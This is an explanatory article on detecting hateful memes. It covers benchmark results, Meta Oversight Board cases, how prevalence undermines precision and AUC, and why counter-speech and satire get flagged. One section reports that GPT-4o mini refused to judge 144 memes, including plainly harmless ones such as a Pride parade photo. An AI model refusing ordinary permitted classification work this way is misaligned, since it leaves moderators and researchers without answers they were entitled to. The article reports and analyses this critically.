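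The same models then judged memes from Pinterest, a site where users collect images by theme. The text-only model had an F1 of 0.33, so misreading could account for its entire loss. The late-fusion model's F1 fell further, to 0.38. One possible reason is that the Pinterest memes had more varied formats. About 15 percent contained only text and 7 percent were screenshots, compared with 1 and 3 percent in Hateful Memes.

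The Pinterest labels are rough, however. Memes that came up in a search for "sexist memes" counted as hateful, and those from searches such as "cute" or "wholesome" did not. A meme mocking sexists could easily appear in the first group, and a model that correctly classified it as not hateful would be marked wrong.

One detector, which used CLIP, performed no worse on memes from Pinterest (F1 0.57) than on Hateful Memes (F1 0.56). CLIP was trained on about 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet, which probably included many kinds of screenshots and jokes. Later general-purpose models have even broader training and can read text directly from an image, without a separate extraction step, but they can still misread stylized or deliberately altered words.

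### Hate made of harmless parts

Broad training does not guarantee that a model will notice hate when neither the words nor the picture is hateful on its own. To test this, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, built a dataset of images with accompanying text. They labelled the text, the image and the combination separately for each example. An example is "easy" if the combination is hateful exactly when at least one part is. The "hard" examples include harmless parts that combine into hate, such as a pun on the word "race", and hateful parts that combine into harmless satire.

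Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each example was hateful. It answered correctly for 93.6 percent of the easy examples but only 24.8 percent of the hard ones. In a breakdown of 165 hard examples, 99 were hateful combinations of harmless parts. GPT-5 missed more than half of these 99, even if all its correct answers on hard examples were among them.

GPT-5 did much better when it was asked to choose between five types of hate and "not hateful" instead of answering yes or no, getting 69.2 percent of the hard examples right. Naming the right type of hate requires recognizing that the example is hateful, so the low score on the yes-or-no question does not show that the model couldn't understand the examples. A platform could miss a lot of hate because of how it words the instruction.

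A debate between models also helped. One model acts as a prosecutor and looks for hidden hostility, another acts as a defender and looks for innocent explanations, and a third acts as the judge. With GPT-5 as the judge, accuracy on the yes-or-no question rose from 24.8 to 69.1 percent on the hard examples and fell by 1 point on the easy ones. The debate requires several model calls per post, which would be expensive to run on every upload to a large platform.

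Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.1 percent on the hard examples without a debate. Comparing this score with those of other models may favor Gemini, because it was one of two models that wrote synthetic captions for the dataset. Synthetic captions may also be tidier than what people post.

### Meaning in the surrounding post

Sometimes the complete meme is harmless and the hate is in the post around it. A picture of an empty classroom with the words "Peace at last" could be a teacher's joke about the summer holidays. Under a post celebrating that a school has expelled its left-handed children, it becomes an attack on them. Hateful Memes cannot test whether detectors catch this because its records contain no posts.

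Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, therefore built M3, a dataset that keeps each meme together with its post. They collected 3.8 million images with posts from early 2024 on X, the Chinese platform Weibo and the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. After software filtered out unsuitable material, three multimodal models labeled the memes. People examined the cases on which the models disagreed, and three graduates then voted on whether to keep each of the 3,179 remaining examples. The final dataset has 2,455 memes, of which 1,318 are hateful.

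Xing and colleagues tested eight models, without training them for the task, first on memes alone and then on memes with their posts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, meme alone | Accuracy, with post | Recall, meme alone | Recall, with post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 53.7 | 53.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 66.5 | 59.5 | 98.0 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.2 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 60.8 |
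| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.3 | 86.5 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 76.7 | 77.1 | 57.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.8 | 86.0 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 85.5 | 80.1 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 41.7 | 59.9 |

Adding the post lowered accuracy for five models and raised it for two. The eighth, the smallest LLaVA model, flagged everything in both tests. Six of the eight also got worse at identifying the type of hate when given the post. Xing and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to combine a meme with its context. They state in an appendix that posts consistently improved performance on all three platforms, but their figures contradict this. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, became slightly less accurate on each platform.

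Recall did rise for four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3. With the post, GPT-4o missed about 140 hateful memes instead of about 260. But it also flagged more than 200 permitted memes, up from about 70, so its accuracy fell slightly.

The labels call for some caution because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the highest accuracy, was one of the three models that produced them, and this gave it an advantage. M3 also defines hate broadly, including political hostility and misinformation about public health. It labels one meme hateful for satirizing Europe's dependence on the United States. A model that does not flag such a meme may be correctly applying a narrower rule.

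This could partly explain the differences between platforms. Even with the post, Gemini 3 caught 71 percent of the hateful memes from 4chan, but only 14 of 132 from X and 21 of 124 from Weibo. Its accuracy on Weibo was still 80.5 percent, because most of the Weibo memes were permitted and it flagged none of those. Xing and colleagues see a weakness in languages other than English, and Weibo is mostly in Chinese. But 4chan users also write openly hateful slurs, while the hate from X and Weibo is more often part of arguments about politics and countries. The comparison does not separate the effects of language and style.

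Performance also varies widely between models. Qwen3-VL-8B caught 67 percent of the hateful memes from Weibo when given the accompanying post and 77 percent without it, so a small open model can catch many hateful Chinese memes.

### Two posts that Meta left up

A hateful post can stay on a platform even after someone reports it, and the detector is not always the cause. The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) concerns a meme that an Instagram user posted in September 2020. The meme shows Squidward, a character from the children's series *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with a speech bubble titled "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". The text disputes the number of Jewish victims and the existence of crematoria at Auschwitz. Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial five weeks after the post.

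Users reported the meme six times, including four times before Meta banned Holocaust denial. Software handled three of those four reports, and a human reviewer found no violation in the other. Meta told the Oversight Board that its rules at the time did not prohibit Holocaust denial by itself, which would make these decisions correct. The Board disagreed because the rules already prohibited mocking the victims of hate crimes.

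Two more reports of the meme came after the ban. Software closed one under a policy that Meta had introduced early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had fewer reviewers available. A human reviewer looked at the other in May 2023 and wrongly decided that the meme was allowed. The user appealed, but the pandemic policy was still in force and software closed the appeal too. Meta removed the meme only after the Board selected the case, and it acknowledges in its *Holocaust Denial Post* that it had left the meme up in error.

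The closed report and the closed appeal were failures of report handling, since nobody judged the meme either time. A better detector might have helped indirectly, because Meta kept reports open if they seemed high-risk. The decision in May 2023 was a human mistake, and the reason for it is unknown because Meta does not require its reviewers to record why they leave a post up.

Meta's software contributed to the failure by not removing the meme automatically in the two and a half years between the ban and that review. The meme was hard to detect because it contains no slur and presents its claims as population statistics. Recognizing it as hate requires knowing the history, or at least the usual arguments of Holocaust deniers.

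Research commissioned by the Oversight Board suggests that users often disguise Holocaust denial. After Meta banned it, terms such as "Holohoax" became much rarer on its platforms, but denial continued in cartoons and in words with symbols in place of vowels. Users also borrowed characters from children's television to get past moderation. A filter that learns one code therefore catches posts that use it, but determined users switch to another.

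The meme's author later said it was a parody of the far right. The Board rejected this partly because the author had replied to critics under the post that the claims were "real history". A detector given only the meme cannot use that reply. M3 would not test whether detectors can use such replies, because it includes the original post but not the discussion below it.

The second case is the deepfake video of a Scottish councillor that a Facebook user posted in November 2025. In it, she appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", which she never said. Much of the hateful meaning is in the speech, so a detector built for images with overlaid text would need a transcript to find it. The opening words about refugees being welcome could also mislead a detector that relies on general tone.

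The councillor and another person reported the video, but Meta's systems gave it too low a priority for human review. Both people appealed, and again no human looked at it. According to the Oversight Board, the album containing the video received more than 5,000 views. The low priority could mean that a model failed to recognize the hate, but it could also have other causes. Both people had reported the video under the rules on bullying, not those on hateful conduct, and Meta's ranking also depends on how fast a post is spreading.

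Human review would probably not have changed the outcome. When the Board brought the video to Meta's attention, Meta reviewed it and decided it broke no rules. According to Meta's page on the Oversight Board case, the company read the sentence as a claim about some refugees, not all or most of them, and thought the video was meant to be funny. A majority of the Board found that the video accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. A minority agreed with Meta that it was not hate speech, because they thought it targeted the politician's supposed views.

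Constantin (2026) notes in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the ruling is binding, so Meta has to remove the video. Leaving it up was a false negative by the Board's standard but a true negative by Meta's own reading. A detector that had learned perfectly from Meta's decisions would also have left it up.

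## Why can a detector with a high AUC still remove mostly innocent posts?

In the original Hateful Memes test set, half of the memes are hateful. On a platform, permitted posts can outnumber hateful ones by hundreds to one, so a detector has far more chances to flag a post by mistake. The change in ratio doesn't affect AUC, but it can lower precision so much that most of the flagged posts are innocent.

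### From a balanced test to a platform

Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of hateful memes (its recall) and 16 percent of permitted ones (its false positive rate). In a test with 500 of each, it flags 400 hateful memes and 80 permitted ones. It classifies 820 of the 1,000 memes correctly, so its accuracy is 82 percent. Of its 480 flags, 400 are correct, so its precision is 83 percent. The recall and false positive rate are invented, but the accuracy is about the same as that of LMM-RGCL, Mei and colleagues' detector, which has an AUC of 0.91.

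To find the precision for another mix of posts, let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate. A share πR of all posts is hateful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is permitted and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula from Bayes' theorem. Recall depends only on the hateful posts and the false positive rate only on the permitted ones, so neither changes when hate becomes rarer. The table shows the results of applying the formula to a million posts.

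| Prevalence | Hateful posts caught | Hateful posts missed | Permitted posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 158,400 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 159,840 | 0.5% |

If one post in a thousand is hateful and the platform removes everything the detector flags, it takes down about 200 permitted posts for each hateful one. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since it rises slightly to 84 percent. A program that never flags anything would be 99.9 percent accurate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about rare events in general.

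The same calculation works for real models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested Qwen2-7B on a balanced set of memes and found 70 percent precision and 34 percent recall, which implies a false positive rate of about 15 percent. The table below also includes GPT-4o, with its results on Harm-P, MultiOFF and PrideMM combined, and the 2026 detector by Kmainasi and colleagues.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
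|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kmainasi and colleagues | 73% | 12.5% | 78% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 34% | 15% | 70% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 1.1% | 89% | 8.1% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o looked very cautious in the tests, but at 1 percent prevalence more than nine in ten of its flags would still be wrong.

These projections assume that a model makes errors at the same rates on a platform as in the test. They may be too pessimistic for Hateful Memes, since ordinary posts are probably easier to classify than its confounders. But even if the first detector's false positive rate were ten times lower, at 1.6 percent, its precision would be only 34 percent at 1 percent prevalence and 4.8 percent at 0.1 percent. When hate is ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to be about ten times lower to keep the same precision.

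### How rare is hate?

The best public evidence comes from text. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly sampled tweets posted on September 21, 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labeled every tweet. On average, 0.7 percent of the tweets were hateful. The share was 0.2 percent in Kenya and 1.7 percent in India.

Twitter may have removed some hateful tweets before they entered the collection, but probably not many, since the collectors captured each tweet ten minutes after it appeared. A larger uncertainty is how often people saw the hateful tweets, because Tonneau and colleagues had no data on views. They cite a UNESCO survey in which two thirds of social media users said they often encounter hate speech. Recommendation algorithms might show hateful posts to more people than the small number of such posts suggests.

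No comparable random sample of memes seems to exist. The multimodal datasets have a much higher share of hateful examples, usually because researchers searched for them. In M3, by Xing and colleagues, 54 percent of the examples are hateful. Among the Pinterest memes in *Memes in the Wild*, the share is 37 percent. HateMM, a set of 1,083 BitChute videos, is 39.8 percent hateful according to *MM-HSD* (2025). MMHS150K, a set of 150,000 tweets with images, has the lowest share, about 25 percent according to *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024).

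The closest multimodal counterpart to HateDay is *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025), which analyzed more than 5 million messages that users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had donated from their WhatsApp groups. A fact-checker examined the 2,019 items, including images and videos, that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" in the last three months of 2023, and found 111 cases of hate speech. At that prevalence, 5.5 percent, the example detector would have a precision of 23 percent. Liu and colleagues did not test a detector, and because the fact-checker examined only viral items, the 5.5 percent is a poor guide to the prevalence of hate speech among all messages.

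A representative study of hateful memes would not require labeling millions of memes. It could use the same method as *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020), which labeled 2,000 popular images and 500 random ones from WhatsApp in India, then weighted each image to correct for its chance of selection. If popular images were 100 times as likely to be sampled, for example, each would count one hundredth as much. The weights made it possible to estimate what proportion of all images were misinformation, and what proportion of all shares those images made up.

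### What 500 permitted memes can't show

A platform that removes posts automatically might want 90 percent of its removals to be correct, and might accept catching only half of the hate. Rearranging the precision formula gives the false positive rate it needs, where P is the desired precision:

F = πR(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

If 0.1 percent of posts are hateful and a detector catches half of them, its false positive rate can be no higher than about 0.0056 percent for 90 percent of the posts it flags to be hateful. Out of a million posts, it would catch 500 hateful ones and could wrongly flag no more than about 56 of the 999,000 permitted ones.

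The original Hateful Memes test set has only 500 permitted memes, far too few to measure a false positive rate that low. A single false positive gives a rate of 0.2 percent, which is 36 times too high. At 50 percent recall and 0.1 percent prevalence, that rate would mean a precision of only 20 percent.

Even a detector that flags none of the 500 permitted memes could have low precision on the platform. A detector with an actual false positive rate of 0.6 percent has about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on those memes, yet its precision on the platform would be below 8 percent. The unseen test set is only slightly better, because with 1,250 permitted memes the smallest false positive rate above zero that it can measure is 0.08 percent.

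A detector with a false positive rate of 0.0056 percent would make ten mistakes on average in a test with about 180,000 permitted memes. Even ten is a small number for estimating the rate. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a test with 10,000 negative examples and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, which also implies about ten errors, and a few more or fewer change the estimate considerably.

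Brabec and colleagues argue against making a test realistic by discarding examples until the proportion of positives matches the platform's, because this throws away information. They tested an image classifier on finding agamas, a kind of lizard, in a collection where one image in a thousand shows one. To estimate precision at 1 percent prevalence, they could keep all the images and adjust the result with the formula, or discard images without agamas until 1 percent of the rest showed one. They tried the second method 30 times, and the estimates varied widely, although each reduced test still had 5,000 images.

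Most posts added to a meme test should therefore be permitted ones. A few hundred hateful memes are enough to estimate recall roughly, and the formula accounts for the proportion of posts that are hateful.

### What AUC averages over

AUC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 percent, as *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) explains. Half of that range lies above 50 percent, where a platform would flag most of its permitted posts. The range from 0 to 1 percent can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC, and the range up to 0.0056 percent at most 0.000056. Even a large difference in recall at the false positive rates that matter for automatic removal may therefore not show in a published AUC.

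Two invented detectors can make different errors and still have the same AUC. Detector A scores 82 percent of hateful posts above every permitted post and scores the rest at random among the permitted ones. Detector B scores 82 percent of permitted posts below every hateful post and scores the rest at random among the hateful ones. With either detector, the hateful post is certain to score higher in 82 percent of random pairs of one hateful and one permitted post, and it scores higher half the time in the other 18 percent. Both therefore have an AUC of 0.82 + 0.09 = 0.91.

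With detector A, a platform could remove 82 percent of hateful posts with no false positives. With detector B, if 0.1 percent of posts were hateful, precision would not exceed about 0.6 percent at any threshold, because B gives its highest scores to both hateful and permitted posts.

Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. For example, if the scores of permitted posts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and those of hateful posts follow another with the same spread but a mean d standard deviations higher, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An AUC of 0.91 requires a d of about 1.90. One possible threshold then gives a false positive rate of 16 percent and a recall of 82 percent, close to the first example in this section.

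For 90 percent precision, recall must be 9(1 − π)/π times the false positive rate, which is 891 times at 1 percent prevalence and 8,991 times at 0.1 percent. At 1 percent prevalence, this requires a threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the mean score of permitted posts, and recall there is only about 0.9 percent. At 0.1 percent prevalence, the threshold rises to 5.55 standard deviations and recall falls to about 0.01 percent, or roughly one hateful post in 7,600.

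These recall figures depend heavily on the assumption that the scores form two bell curves. LMM-RGCL also has an AUC of 0.91, but its highest scores may separate hateful posts from innocent ones much better or much worse than the bell curves do, and the AUC doesn't show which.

### Partial AUC and precision-recall curves

Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve within a chosen range of false positive rates. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average recall over that range. For false positive rates up to 1 percent, the average recall is 82 percent for detector A and 3 percent for detector B. According to *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019), the measure arose from needs such as medical screening, where a test must have a very low false positive rate.

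An example in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) shows that a model can have a higher AUC than another but a lower partial AUC, so the choice of range matters. A platform may also have no use for a detector that catches almost nothing. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) proposes counting only the area above a minimum recall in such cases.

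Partial AUC doesn't solve the problem of small test sets. With 500 permitted memes, the range up to a 1 percent false positive rate depends on the five permitted memes with the highest scores. A platform also has to choose the range based on how common hateful memes are among its posts, because partial AUC does not take prevalence into account.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, so it shows how much hate a platform can catch while keeping, say, 90 percent of its flags correct. Average precision summarizes the curve in one number. It is calculated by ranking the posts from highest to lowest score, finding the precision at the position of each hateful post, and taking the mean.

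Suppose a detector ranks ten posts, and the two hateful ones are in second and tenth place. Precision is 1/2 at the first hateful post and 2/10 at the second, so average precision is 0.35. Moving the first hateful post up one place raises average precision to 0.60, while moving the second up one place raises it only to 0.36. Each change fixes one wrongly ordered pair out of 16, so AUC rises from 7/16 to 8/16 in both cases.

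McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that correcting any neighboring wrongly ordered pair raises AUC by the same amount, while the area under the precision-recall curve rises more for corrections near the top of the ranking. They reject the common claim that the precision-recall area is always better when one class is rare, and argue that the choice should depend on which errors do the most harm. They recommend AUC if missed cases are especially harmful or if nobody knows yet how people will use the model, and the precision-recall area if false positives are harmful and fairness between groups is not a concern.

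On a global platform, choosing a model by its average precision can be unfair to users in countries where hate is less common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with prevalences of 5 percent and 1 percent. When they selected changes to a model by the precision-recall area, performance improved mostly for the first group, and in one version of the experiment the AUC for the second group fell. On Twitter, where hate was much more common in India than in Kenya, a combined average precision could favor a model that improved for Indian users but not for Kenyan ones. Calculating the score separately for each country would avoid this.

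McDermott and colleagues also argue that misleadingly high AUC values don't matter as long as they rank models correctly. This is reasonable when researchers only want to compare models, but it doesn't help a platform that wants to know how many permitted posts it will remove. Detectors A and B show that the ranking can be uninformative too.

Precision-recall curves change with prevalence, so a curve from a balanced test makes a detector look far better than it would be on a platform. Brabec and colleagues show that even the order of two models can change. Suppose a stricter detector has a recall of 50 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. On a balanced test, its F1 is 0.66, well below the 0.82 of the detector with 80 percent recall and a 16 percent false positive rate. At the platform's 1 percent prevalence, the stricter detector does better, with an F1 of 0.40 against 0.09.

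*Resolving power* (2023) warns that measured precision-recall curves are imprecise when there are few examples and one class is rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of software that looks for early signs of cancer in the esophagus, points out that neither the AUC nor the area under the precision-recall curve measures how much work the false alarms create. Moderators would need to know this to plan their staffing.

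### When 0.95 means 16 percent

Prevalence also changes what a detector's score means. Suppose a detector was trained on balanced data, in which half the memes are hateful, and is well calibrated on that data, so that 95 percent of the memes it scores at 0.95 are hateful. The odds that such a meme is hateful are 19 to 1. Before scoring, the odds were 1 to 1, so the evidence in the meme multiplied them by 19.

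On a platform with 1 percent prevalence, the odds start at 1 to 99. The same evidence raises them to 19 to 99, a probability of 19/118, or about 0.16. At 0.1 percent prevalence the probability is about 0.02. In general, a score p from balanced data becomes

pπ / (pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π))

A platform that automatically removed every post with an uncorrected score above 0.95 would therefore remove some posts that are probably permitted. At 1 percent prevalence, a post would need a score of about 0.9995 for the platform to be 95 percent sure that it breaks the rules. Very few test memes may score that high, which would make it hard to check the detector's calibration there.

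The correction assumes that only the proportion of hateful posts changes. If the permitted posts on the platform are easier or harder to classify than those in the training data, the platform has to check the probabilities against its own labeled posts. The correction keeps all posts in the same order, so AUC stays the same and can't show whether a score of 0.95 means a 95 percent or a 2 percent chance that a post is hateful.

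### Testing detectors on a random day of Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues tested public hate-speech detectors on their random tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a collection of short test cases for known difficulties. Average precision was 87.2 percent on HateCheck, 40 percent on the academic datasets and 9.4 percent on the random tweets. For Indonesian, the best open-source detector's average precision fell from 90.2 percent on academic data to 3.5 percent on the random tweets.

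Part of this fall occurs because hate is rarer in the random tweets. A detector that assigns scores at random has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, which is 0.7 percent in the random tweets but far higher in datasets rich in hate. An average precision of 9.4 percent is therefore much better than chance, but it is too low for automatic removal. No detector had both precision and recall above 50 percent at any threshold in any of the 12 samples.

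The tweets were also difficult to classify. On average, offensive tweets that did not attack a protected group made up almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Such tweets were at least 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in every language. Most permitted posts on a platform may be easy to classify, but a detector with a high threshold mainly makes mistakes on the difficult ones.

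The Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets, so its figures are very uncertain. The study covers only text, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. The two general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, had 8 billion parameters each, and today's much larger models may do considerably better. The scoring method also put these two at a disadvantage. Each model labeled every tweet "hateful" or "non-hateful" three times, and the tweet's score was the share of "hateful" answers. This allowed only four possible scores, too few to rank the most suspicious tweets finely.

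### Review queues, reports and other signals

Many flagged posts go to reviewers, and a detector that is useless for automatic removal can still help them. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that, in most languages and countries, reviewers would find 20 to 40 percent of the hateful tweets by checking the 1 percent of tweets with the highest scores. If they checked the same number of tweets chosen at random, they would find about 1 percent of the hateful ones.

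The normal-score example, with an AUC of 0.91, gives a similar result. If 1 percent of posts are hateful, a queue of the highest-scoring 1 percent of posts would contain about 29 percent of the hateful posts, and about 29 percent of the queue would be hateful. If 0.1 percent of posts are hateful, the queue would still contain about a third of them, but only 3 percent of the queue would be hateful.

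AUC is a sensible measure for a queue that reviewers will eventually finish, because the order of the whole queue matters. If they only have time for the top, partial AUC, calculated over a range that matches their capacity, is a better measure.

To find more than 80 percent of the hate with public detectors, people would have to review at least 10 percent of all tweets, or about 5.1 million English tweets a day, which would be expensive. The workload is more manageable in smaller markets. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) estimates that moderators could catch 60 percent of the hate on Nigerian Twitter by reviewing about ten thousand flagged tweets a day.

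User reports raise the share of hateful posts among those the detector judges. If 20 percent of reported posts were hateful, the detector with 80 percent recall and a 16 percent false positive rate would have a precision of 56 percent on them. However, people often report posts because they look hateful, so the permitted ones are probably harder to classify. If the false positive rate on reported posts were 30 percent, precision would be 40 percent. This calculation must use the prevalence among the posts the detector judges. Since 2025 Meta has waited for user reports before acting on less severe violations, so the prevalence among all uploads would be the wrong figure for those posts.

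Platforms can also use information that public detectors lack. Tonneau and colleagues mention a user's history, connections between accounts and the surrounding conversation. Such signals can help a lot because independent evidence multiplies the odds that a post is hateful. A flag from the example detector multiplies them by 80/16, or 5, which at 1 percent prevalence raises them from 1:99 to 5:99. If another signal, such as a record of earlier violations, is 20 times as common among hateful posts as among permitted ones, the odds become 100:99, a probability of about 50 percent. In practice the signals overlap. If an account has a record of violations because the same detector flagged its earlier posts, the record adds less than the multiplication suggests. A platform can measure how well the combination works by checking a sample of its removals. Meta calls the share of removals that prove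 correct its enforcement precision.

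## Why are satire and counter-speech flagged as hate?

A detector with a high threshold acts only on the posts that look most hateful, but some of those posts oppose hate. People who answer a hostile post often quote it, and satirists imitate the people they mock, so their words and pictures match those of a hateful post.

*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) lists several kinds of counter-speech, such as presenting facts, denouncing the hate, asking questions, pointing out hypocrisy and using humor. A factual correction may need only a few words of the original claim, but mocking a claim or showing that it contradicts another usually means reproducing it in full, which leaves more hostile material that could trigger a detector.

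### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to hate speech. A person who writes that Jews are greedy uses a stereotype. A reply in the paper's data mentions it: "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". Similarly, a person who shouts a slur at a stranger uses it, while someone who repeats the slur to the police to report what was shouted only mentions it.

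Careful writers use quotation marks or italics to show that they are mentioning a phrase rather than using it, but people often leave these marks out online. In a meme, the only sign may be the frame of a screenshot or the expression on a cartoon face.

Satire may have no such sign. In the earlier example of a man guarding a drawer of scissors, the caption "First they smudge the ink, then they take the country" does not attribute the fear of left-handed people to anyone. Readers recognize the joke because the fear is absurd. If a movement were campaigning against left-handed people, the same meme could be its propaganda.

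When members of a group reclaim a slur, they call each other by it with affection or pride, not to attack anyone. They are using the word rather than quoting it, so teaching a detector to recognize quotations would not help with these posts.

### Why roses instead of a skunk do not test this

Replacing the skunk with roses changes the meme's meaning from an insult to a compliment. A detector can therefore classify both versions correctly from the combined meaning of the image and text, without determining whether the person who posted the meme agrees with it.

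Satire requires that second step. A detector might correctly identify that the scissors meme presents left-handed people as a threat to the country, and flag it for that reason. A benign confounder for this meme might keep the picture and change the caption to "Stocktaking day at the stationery shop". The detector would classify that version as harmless because the threat is gone. It could classify every confounder in the benchmark correctly this way and still flag all satire.

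Hateful Memes contains some satire but does not label it, so a detector's overall accuracy does not show how it handles satire. If one test meme in a hundred were satirical, a detector that wrongly flagged them all and made no other mistakes would still be 99 percent accurate.

### Counter-speech in plain text

Gligorić and colleagues tested language models on hateful statements and on human experts' replies to them. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9 percent of the replies as hate speech. Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, wrongly flagged 20 percent based on its toxicity score, and a classifier trained on the ToxiGen dataset wrongly flagged 24 percent. These rates are approximate because they are consistent with a sample of just 90 replies, of which GPT-4 would have flagged eight.

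When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether a text used hateful language or mentioned it, the model misclassified 20 percent of the mentions as uses. In the tests on hate and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the replies it had misclassified as uses, but only 4.5 percent of the others. The misclassification may have caused the wrong flags, or some replies may be harder to classify in both tests.

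Quotation marks did not help GPT-4, which flagged about 29 percent of the replies that contained them and 7 percent of those that did not. The 29 percent figure appears to rest on only seven replies, but the misinformation test showed the same pattern. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote more severe language when quotation marks let them distance themselves from it.

The group under attack also mattered, as GPT-4 flagged 12 percent of replies to hate against Jews but about 1 percent of replies to hate against women. The names of some groups may be enough on their own to trigger a flag. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a similar error, in which LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku both flagged a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish" and cited derogatory or stereotypical language that the meme did not contain.

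Gligorić and colleagues removed most of GPT-4's errors on counter-speech by rewriting the prompt. They explained the difference between use and mention, added examples, and told the model to reason step by step. The share of counter-speech replies it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, but the share of hateful statements it caught also fell, from 80 to 77.6 percent. Whether a platform gains from the new prompt depends on how common each kind of post is and how much harm each error does.

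These replies are probably easier to classify than most counter-speech in memes, because experts wrote them as serious answers to hate and most state their disagreement openly.

### The memes GPT-4o mini refused to judge

*Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025) tested a multimodal model on 497 memes from the Hateful Memes training set. Ten responses were unreadable, which left 487.

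| | Counted as flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | 113 | 12 |
| Permitted memes | 104 | 258 |

This gives a recall of 90 percent, a precision of 52 percent and a false positive rate of 29 percent. The model seems to catch nearly all hate but raise many false alarms. However, the way the study counts refusals changes how these figures should be interpreted.

GPT-4o mini refused to analyze 144 of the memes, with messages such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." According to an appendix, the researchers counted every refusal as a "hateful" verdict. The 217 flagged memes therefore include the 144 refusals, and GPT-4o mini called only 73 memes hateful. The paper describes the table as excluding the refusals and covering 343 memes, but the table adds up to 487, which is 343 plus the 144 refusals.

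Only 113 of the flagged memes were hateful, so at least 31 of the refused memes must have been permitted. By the same reasoning, at least 40 of the hateful memes counted as caught were refusals. If a platform sent refused memes to human reviewers instead of removing them, the model's verdicts would catch at most 73 of the 125 hateful memes, or 58 percent.

*Beyond Accuracy* tested the same model on a different set of 500 memes from the benchmark. Recall was 51 to 57 percent, depending on the prompt, and the false positive rate was 23 to 26 percent. The high recall in the first study therefore seems to depend on the prompt, the memes or the treatment of refusals, but the model flagged about a quarter of permitted memes in both studies.

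Selvanayagam and Kurti then sent the image of each refused meme to the model without its text. The model refused 72 of the images, and the researchers attributed the other 72 refusals to the text. They conclude that separate filters for images and text block memes before the model can process the two together. The experiment does not establish this, because they never sent the text alone. The combination of image and text may have caused some of the refusals they attributed to the text.

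Some refusals were clearly unreasonable, whatever caused them. The model refused to analyze a picture of a Pride parade, a popular image of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing, and a harmless meme about India's development since independence.

GPT-4o mini identified a meme about "white guilt" as satirical but still flagged it for "belittling" the idea of accountability. The error came from treating mockery of an idea as an attack on people, not from a refusal. Selvanayagam and Kurti do not report how many of the 104 false positives were satirical, so their study doesn't show how often this error occurs.

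### Tests of newer models

Sun and colleagues' 2026 dataset tests models newer than GPT-4o mini, which came out in July 2024, on a closely related problem. Its middle group, between the easy and hard examples described earlier, has almost 300 test examples in which either the text or the image looks hateful but the other makes the whole harmless. In one, the image is a meme threatening transgender women, and the text calls it "violence wrapped in hate speech". GPT-4o labeled this post hateful.

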